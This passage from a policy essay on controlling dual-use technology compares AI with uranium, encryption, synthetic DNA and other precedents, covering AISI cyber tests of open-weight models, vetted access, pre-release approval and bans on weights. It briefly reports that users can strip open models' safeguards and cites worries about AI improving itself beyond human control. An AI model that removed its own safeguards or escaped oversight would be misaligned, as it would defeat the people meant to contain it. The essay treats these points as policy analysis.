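| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

The headline range therefore describes the best open-weight model of the time, GLM-5.2. The second open-weight model was further behind on long attacks. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. The networks also lack some defences that a well-protected company would have, including human defenders.

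Other features of the tests probably make the open models look slightly weaker than they are. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them, whereas a determined user could. The open models' safeguards barely interfered with testing. The results apply only to cyber abilities.

The open models were also much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. An attacker with a fixed budget could make far more attempts with an open model, though extra attempts don't help with steps that it can't do.

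### Using the adaptation buffer

The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models gives defenders with access to the closed models time to adapt, which AISI calls "preparation time". If a developer gave defenders private access to a model two months before its public release, they would have six to nine months to prepare instead of four to seven.

It also matters how much better the closed models become in the meantime. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the advantage that closed models have over open ones is:

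*ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ 4.7)*

If open-weight models lag the best closed model by four to seven months, then by the time an open-weight model can attempt a given attack, defenders with the best closed model can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. With the earlier lag of six to ten months, the ratio would have been 2.4 to 4.4.

These figures are averages over a period that ended before the largest jump. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than the trend. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026, but AISI said that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump. There are signs that it took longer. A joint American and British assessment rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent Chinese models, including Kimi K3, as significantly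 behind. In November, danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, wrote in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that the gap in general ability and AI research was probably widening.

Whether a few months is enough depends on the danger. A software company can write and distribute a patch within weeks of learning about a flaw, although many organisations install patches late. Defences against a new disease take much longer. In a July post for Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei worried that capable models might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case. For biology, a few months would therefore mostly help in deciding whether to publish a model at all.

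### Vetted users and approval before release

Project Glasswing is a form of customer screening in which Anthropic gives its most dangerous model only to organisations it trusts, much as a DNA supplier might sell sensitive sequences only to known laboratories. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI similarly limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in the same month, after the government asked it to.

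Such programmes make monitoring easier, because when an alarm involves one of a few hundred known companies, the host can ring the company and ask what it was doing. Deciding whom to admit is difficult, since attackers may target hospitals and small software projects that nobody running a vetting programme has heard of. Nationality also mattered in June, when American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before Anthropic's foreign partners did.

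Under approval before release, the government checks the model as well as its users. As of early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to create a regulator with power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the publication Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A separate bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause advanced AI development. None of these proposals has become law.

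Amodei wants compulsory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Tech Policy Press argues that such tests are pointless unless the government can also ban models that fail, including open-weight ones.

Testing has to be stricter for open-weight models because publishing the weights cannot be undone. Testers can approve the release of a hosted model, watch what happens and reverse the decision. Before approving an open-weight model, they have to consider what it could do after users have removed its safeguards and improved it with extra training, perhaps using methods that don't exist yet.

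### Could a government ban open weights?

The July industry letter compared open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Many people took Anthropic's warnings as a call to ban open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei denied this and said a ban would not address his most serious security concerns. He called for compulsory testing, tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. He also rejected the letter's claim that open weights necessarily make AI safer.

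Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on published weights would look like and whether any government could carry it out. The usual objection is that people share published weights worldwide within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng making this objection and likens it to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns.

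How well the United States could enforce a ban on open-weight models depends on what the ban covers. The US government could easily stop American companies from publishing weights, since there are few of them and they have a lot to lose, but it has no such power over Chinese companies. It could also stop American cloud companies from running banned models for customers. That would matter for the largest models, which can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. But some open-weight models already fit on a personal device, and a ban on private copies would be about as hard to enforce as the old ban on exporting the encryption program PGP. As smaller models improve, restricting cloud companies will do less to limit access.

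Khawam (2026) takes a similar middle position in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but that export controls can still help if applied at the right chokepoints, and only there. The more promising chokepoints come before publication, when governments can control the chips that train a model and hosts can restrict the bulk access that a rival would need for distillation.

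*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes replacing the choice between open and closed models with several levels of access. It says a model's openness should depend on a rigorous risk assessment, not on ideology or commercial pressure. The report found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model, so someone would first have to write one.

### Are weights speech?

An American licence requirement for publishing weights would face a free-speech challenge, as the encryption rules did in Bernstein's case. Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because programmers can read source code for the ideas it expresses, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. The 2026 appeals court ruling on gun files, which required publishers to show that their code expresses something, would also favour the government.

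Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the US Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still consider limits on open release or hosted access a prior restraint, which was the appeals panel's objection to encryption licences in Bernstein's case. They also think that the text a model produces is probably protected, so a rule about weights can still restrict what people read and write.

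Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that the status of weights is unclear but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. American courts have usually looked for clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. The June order was a confidential letter with no detailed reasons, so it would have done badly on all three. A system with these protections would be slower to act in an emergency, but less likely to fail at its first court hearing.

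### Competing with Chinese models

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that if American companies abandoned this market, the rest of the world would use models with weaker protections. Hedlin wants the United States to develop open models that lack dangerous abilities from the start and have safeguards that are harder to remove, then share the methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. The two countries could also agree on common rules more easily if both had open models subject to them.

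To achieve this, Hedlin proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. Hedlin also proposes that agencies that need to run their own models should prefer American open ones, and that the leading companies could sell distillation rights, which would let American open-weight developers legally train on answers from those companies' models.

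The last idea would turn a loss into income, but it would also move abilities from hosted models to published ones faster, which would shorten the buffer. The plan depends on safeguards that still work once users have the model, and AISI's tests suggest that most current safeguards don't.

*An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a Manhattan Institute paper by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes that the leading AI companies get an antitrust safe harbour in return for publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. The companies want this legal protection so that they can cooperate on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Each open-weight model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release. The institute says that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are occasional and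 unpredictable.

Tying publication to an evaluation would give overseers a checkpoint they lack today. But a fixed schedule would pressure evaluators to pass a model on time, and companies that didn't value the legal protection could decline the deal.

danielms thinks the whole debate is a distraction. On this view, the urgent danger is that AI systems will improve themselves until nobody can contain them, and current open-weight models are too weak to start that process. Small laboratories also lack the compute for it. Governments should therefore stop development at the leading companies, which would not require a ban on open weights. The argument is about loss of control over AI, so it leaves open what to do about people who misuse the models that already exist.

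### China's choice

The Chinese government has so far let its companies publish weights, but it could stop them, and American policy would look quite different if it did. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, and some observers took this as a final decision. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees, because in the same speech Xi asked for AI to be secure and controllable and for better measures against losing control of it. Webster thinks Beijing wants both open source and control, and has not yet decided how to balance them.

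Publishing model weights has served China well. It has put Chinese technology into products around the world, attracted investors and talent to startups, and undercut expensive American models. It also suits companies left short of chips by American export controls, since users who download a model run it on their own hardware.

Webster thinks political dissent is unlikely to change Beijing's mind, because people in China can reach large audiences only through platforms that verify their identity and monitor their posts. Cyberattacks on Chinese targets are a more plausible reason, since anyone, including China's enemies, can use an open-weight model. Webster infers from the releases so far that officials did not consider the risk of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. They could decide differently about a more capable model, but copies of the earlier ones would still be on computers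 all over the world.

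## What the cases share and where they differ

The nine technologies differ in how they are supplied, how easily overseers can see misuse and how well oversight has held up.

| Case | What became cheap | Physical or copyable | Suppliers | Visibility of misuse | Main tool | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | Small centrifuge plants | Physical | A handful for some key parts, though many states can make their own | Low without access, because a plant can look like any factory | Export controls and inspections | Nine nuclear-armed states, with several programmes delayed or exposed |
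| High-performance computers | Computing speed | Physical, but easy to build from ordinary parts | Few at first, then many | Low, because owners can hide what a computer is doing | Performance threshold for exports | Seven increases in the limit, with control given up below it |
| Encryption | Secrecy | Copyable | Anyone with a copy | Low | Export controls | Mostly abandoned in 2000 |
| Drug and explosive ingredients | Home production | Physical and used up | Few manufacturers, thousands of shops | High for drug use and bombings, low for preparation | Purchase limits and customer screening | Fewer home drug laboratories but no clear fall in drug use, and an unknown effect on bombings |
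| Synthetic DNA | DNA made to order | Physical, from copyable sequences | Over 700, a few of which make most of the DNA | Some clues in the order, none after delivery | Screening of orders and customers | Most DNA screened, but by a minority of suppliers |
| Consumer drones | Stable, easy flight | Physical | One dominant maker, plus home builders | High for the drone, low for its pilot | Registration and Remote ID | Owners who comply can be identified |
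| Banknote copying | Colour copying | Physical notes from copyable images | A few large makers of copiers and software | High, because cashiers and banks check notes | Built-in control | Counterfeits still rare, partly thanks to better notes |
| 3D-printed guns | Making guns at home | Copyable designs, physical printers | Many | Low until police recover a gun | Limits on files and kits, with printer controls planned | Designs still circulating, and more printed guns recovered |
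| AI models | Any given level of ability | Copyable models, physical chips | Few for advanced chips and leading hosted models, more for open-weight models | High for the host, none for private copies | Compute thresholds, chip export controls and hosting | Open-weight models a few months behind in cyber ability in mid-2026 |

### Four explanations of success

A control succeeds if it makes a harmful use rarer or later than it would otherwise have been. By that standard, the controls on banknotes and uranium have worked best, although other measures also helped in both cases. The controls on encryption have been among the least successful. Several other cases are too recent or too poorly measured to judge.

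One explanation is concentrated supply. When there are only a few suppliers, an authority can supervise them closely or persuade all of them to cooperate, as central banks did with the makers of copiers. Concentration also explains why closing two chemical companies disrupted the American methamphetamine market so badly. Drones fit this explanation worst, because even a dominant supplier needs a reason to cooperate. DJI's dominance gave its no-fly zones a wide reach, but it also let the company end most of that protection with a single decision.

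Physical inputs should also be easier to control than information. Encryption programs and gun designs fit this pattern, since regulators lost control of both soon after someone posted them online. High-performance computers fit it least well, because buyers could link ordinary computers instead. To be controllable, a physical input therefore has to be hard to replace as well as hard to copy. Hosted AI models are also an exception, because their files are easy to copy but can still be controlled as the owner never hands them over.

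Regulation also works better when its target is narrow, as the contrast between banknotes and gun parts shows. Uranium enrichment fits this pattern worst, because its controls have one of the better records even though the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

Finally, rules may last longer if suppliers gain from them. Computer and software companies lost sales to export controls and lobbied against them, while large DNA companies want a screening law that would make their competitors bear the same costs they do. Explosive ingredients fit this explanation worst. American chemical companies campaigned to keep the government's programme for protecting chemical sites, but Congress let it lapse. Uranium also fits poorly, because controls delayed some weapons programmes even though many suppliers would have earned more without them.

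Each explanation has at least one serious exception, so the answer may be some combination of them. Nine cases are too few to determine which combination, because four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways.

### Why the record is hard to read

These nine technologies are also not a random sample. They are well documented, often because they caused a public argument. They would therefore leave out any control that worked so quietly that nobody wrote about it, and any technology that spread without causing much harm. The cases are not independent either. The US Commerce Department has handled export controls on computers, encryption, gun designs and AI chips, so similar failures may partly reflect the habits of one agency.

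Prevented misuse is harder still to observe. Suppose that a dangerous technology has been on sale for 20 years and nobody has used it in an attack. If attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, a common statistical rule gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with that record:

*highest plausible number of attacks per year ≈ 3 ÷ years without an attack*

For 20 years this comes to 0.15 attacks a year, or about one every seven years. The record is therefore consistent with either a negligible danger or a considerable one. It also doesn't show whether screening stopped attackers or there were none to stop.

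The same lack of data weakens claims that the danger is growing. In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson responded to warnings that guns, germs, hacking and other tools let ever smaller groups do more damage. He had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms, and he worried that policies designed around extreme cases would turn out badly. But past data would not reveal a danger that depends on a future invention, and such a danger is what most concerns people who want to restrict access.

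### Restricting access

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. He calls this thought experiment "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, but bombs turned out to need fissile material, which is difficult to make.

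Szilard would have had no good way to keep the secret. Other physicists would not have stopped publishing unless he told them why, and telling them would have spread the idea. If the government had banned nuclear physics, students shut out of the field would have tried to guess why, and some would have succeeded. Scientists abroad would eventually have made the same discovery.

Controlling the materials would have been just as hard. A government could confiscate batteries and windows, but people would hide some and broken glass would remain everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb.

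Bostrom's broader hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating with one another. "Devastation" means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

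A technology does not have to be as cheap as glass to qualify if a single use can do enough harm. Most cities would probably survive if five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but if the same team could make a virus that killed billions, it would only have to succeed once to cause a global catastrophe.

Bostrom also explains why it would help only a little to reduce the number of people who want to cause mass destruction. Suppose that a government somehow halved that number. This would prevent devastation only if the old number was large enough to cause it and the new number was not. If the number of attackers needed could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely, the chance of this is:

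*log₁₀(2) ÷ 6 ≈ 5%*

Bostrom estimates that halving the number would reduce the risk by 5% or 10%. For the worst technologies, the remaining option is to catch almost everyone who begins to prepare an attack. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a camera and microphone, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers review what it finds. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom warns that it could entrench a despotic government and does not judge whether its benefits would outweigh that danger.

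Less extreme threats would need less extreme measures. For biology, Bostrom suggests requiring background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that people don't need their own synthesizers.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose restrictions specifically for AI. They assess any dual-use technology by whether it favours attack or defence and whether misuse could be catastrophic. They argue that a technology should spread freely if it favours defence, but not if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. If it favours attack but the harm would stay local, they consider the answer debatable.

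They think AI often favours attack, especially in biology and against critical infrastructure, so they want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records, and officials would verify the disposal of old chips. AI companies would protect their model weights from theft and block dangerous requests, and countries would agree not to publish the weights of any model that matched an expert virologist.

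The plan is meant to stop terrorists and small hostile states. Hendrycks and colleagues think that protecting AI secrets from a rival superpower would take years of extreme effort and drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

### Using the time before access spreads

Toner agrees that advanced AI could enable catastrophic attacks and that some people would attempt them, but argues that restrictions can only delay access. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate how short the delay can be with OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, according to an estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

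Toner therefore wants governments to use the adaptation buffer for ambitious projects. They might help power companies improve their security, fund vaccines that work against many viruses, and expand disease monitoring.

Bernardi and colleagues divide such measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. For an attack on a power grid, avoidance might mean international agreements that make it easier to prosecute the attackers. Defence makes an attack less likely to succeed, for example by using AI to protect the grid's computers. Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack through spare equipment and plans for rapid repair. Similar measures on British roads, such as speed limits and safety campaigns, have helped to reduce pedestrian deaths without a ban on cars.

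These measures also make it safer to leave a technology available. If hospitals could contain an outbreak quickly, a government would have less reason to stop students from using AI to learn about viruses. Bernardi and colleagues still want some controls on AI, because adaptation does not eliminate the harm from misuse.

Toner admits that the time available may be too short. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make existing models much better at hacking. Defences can also take longer to build than planned.

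### Keeping access wide

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues against trying to limit who can get powerful AI. They expect AI to spread gradually through society, as electricity and computers did, and think the main defences against misuse should be outside the models.

A model often lacks the information to tell whether a request is harmful. An attacker who wants to steal an employee's password might ask for a persuasive email, and so might a marketing department. A model that refused both would be useless to honest customers. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the attack without restricting who may write emails.

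They also argue that restrictions create new weaknesses. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, a flaw in one model affects all the products that use it, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. Restrictions could also mean that only researchers at a few companies have the access they need to study safety. If a secret model leaked, a society that had relied on secrecy would have few other defences.

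A May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the same two authors proposes three signs that a government intervention is "extraordinary" and needs a stronger justification: it responds to expected rather than demonstrated harm, it restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or it bypasses the normal policymaking process. The order that shut down Anthropic's newest models a month later arguably showed all three.

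Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience is also difficult. It requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the federal government has a poor record on all three. An order to a single company is quicker, but they still prefer to repair the ordinary process, partly because governments will need it for the next powerful technology too.

### Where the three positions part

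The three positions differ most clearly on how long control can last. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions on AI can provide a delay of a few months. Toner is sceptical of any restriction meant to last more than a couple of years, while Hendrycks and colleagues want lasting controls on chips. There are precedents for each view among the other technologies, since closing the two methamphetamine suppliers had an effect for about 18 months and nuclear controls have mattered for decades.

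The comparison between chips and enriched uranium is weakest on the amount required. A bomb still needs kilograms of fissile material, whereas the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its performance. This is good evidence that compute makes models better, but it doesn't show that a dangerous ability will always need a lot of compute. Toner thinks export controls could still limit who builds the largest computing clusters, but could not prevent someone from running eight chips in a basement.

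People also disagree about whether defenders can keep up with attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise that some organisations are slow to fix their software. A power or water company may run the same program for decades because it can't interrupt the service or because the developer has gone out of business. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that test software automatically at a scale no person could match. Anyone, including an attacker, can download one, but fuzzers have become an important defensive tool.

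These examples conflict less than they seem to. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. The balance between attack and defence differs between fields and between organisations, so a single rule for all AI abilities would be too strict for some and too weak for others. Bostrom, Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan all favour more supervision of synthetic DNA, even though they disagree about access to AI.

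The hardest disagreement is over how to weigh misuse against surveillance and concentrated power. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to cause mass destruction and impossible to deter. That is at least 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. A monitoring system that caught 8,000 such people but wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each dangerous one. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. Staying within that ratio would require a false alarm rate of no more than about 0.01%.

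Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can calculate whether such sacrifices are worthwhile. Estimates of the risk from AI often differ by orders of magnitude because there is no set of similar past events to base them on. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore prefer policies that would do some good, or at least no harm, even if their own view of AI were wrong.

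Some of their recommendations don't meet that standard. They favour publishing capable models, while accepting that this could make a future superintelligent AI harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course. But a government that changed course could stop only new releases. People who favour restriction have a similar problem, because a surveillance system built for one emergency would be hard to dismantle. The adaptation buffer avoids the worst of both risks, but only if it is long enough and governments use it.

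### What the histories can teach about AI

The choice of comparison can largely determine the policy. Someone who compares AI with uranium is likely to propose tracking computer chips, while someone who compares it with encryption may conclude that control is hopeless. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and personal computing. The nuclear comparison suggests strict safety rules, the industrial one suggests retraining workers and protecting competition, and the computing one suggests that use will spread widely while production stays concentrated. All three could be right about different aspects of AI.

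The nuclear comparison has been studied the most. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics point out that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes much faster than nuclear technology did. There is also no agreement about AI's dangers like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

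Hatz argues that comparing two technologies can be useful even when they differ this much. A comparison can provide concepts such as deterrence, make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and show which approaches have failed. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. According to one study in the review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and stood to gain from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. This suggests that China is unlikely to support limits on AI that look designed to keep it behind.

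Several of the works warn against reading too much into the nuclear record. Nuclear weapons emerged only once, nobody can rerun the history with different policies, and the surviving documents may be biased. Hatz adds that AI may change so quickly that by the time researchers have finished studying one comparison, another is more relevant.

Comparing several precedents reduces the risk of choosing a convenient one. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares international agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology and on export controls, including what the agreements were supposed to do and how countries broke the rules. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) compares AI with successful arms control on eight dimensions and finds conditions for AI less favourable on most of them. That comparison is qualitative, so other researchers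 could reasonably score the dimensions differently.

Precedents for accepting or rejecting new government powers are also mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the failure of encryption controls as a warning, but they also mention dynamite, which anarchists and others used in so many attacks that Americans came to accept more surveillance. The outcome for bomb-making instructions was in between. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on publishing them online, but the law that eventually passed applies only to people who knowingly help someone commit a crime.

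These histories are more useful for AI policy when each is compared with the part of AI it resembles. Chips raise many of the same problems as high-performance computers, because officials have to set a performance limit and track the hardware after sale. Published model weights resemble encryption programs and gun designs, which nobody could take back once they were released. Companies that host models resemble DNA suppliers, because they can check both the customer and the request but may lose business by doing so. A precedent for one part is weak evidence about the others. For instance, the failure to stop copies of PGP is no reason to expect that a host can't screen its users.

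Past experience also gives little guidance on whether AI itself might escape human control. The forum essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor conclude too quickly from AI's gradual effects so far that it belongs with earlier technologies. Toner notes that societies have often adapted to new tools in the hands of dangerous people, but they have no experience with machines more capable than humans, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work with such machines.
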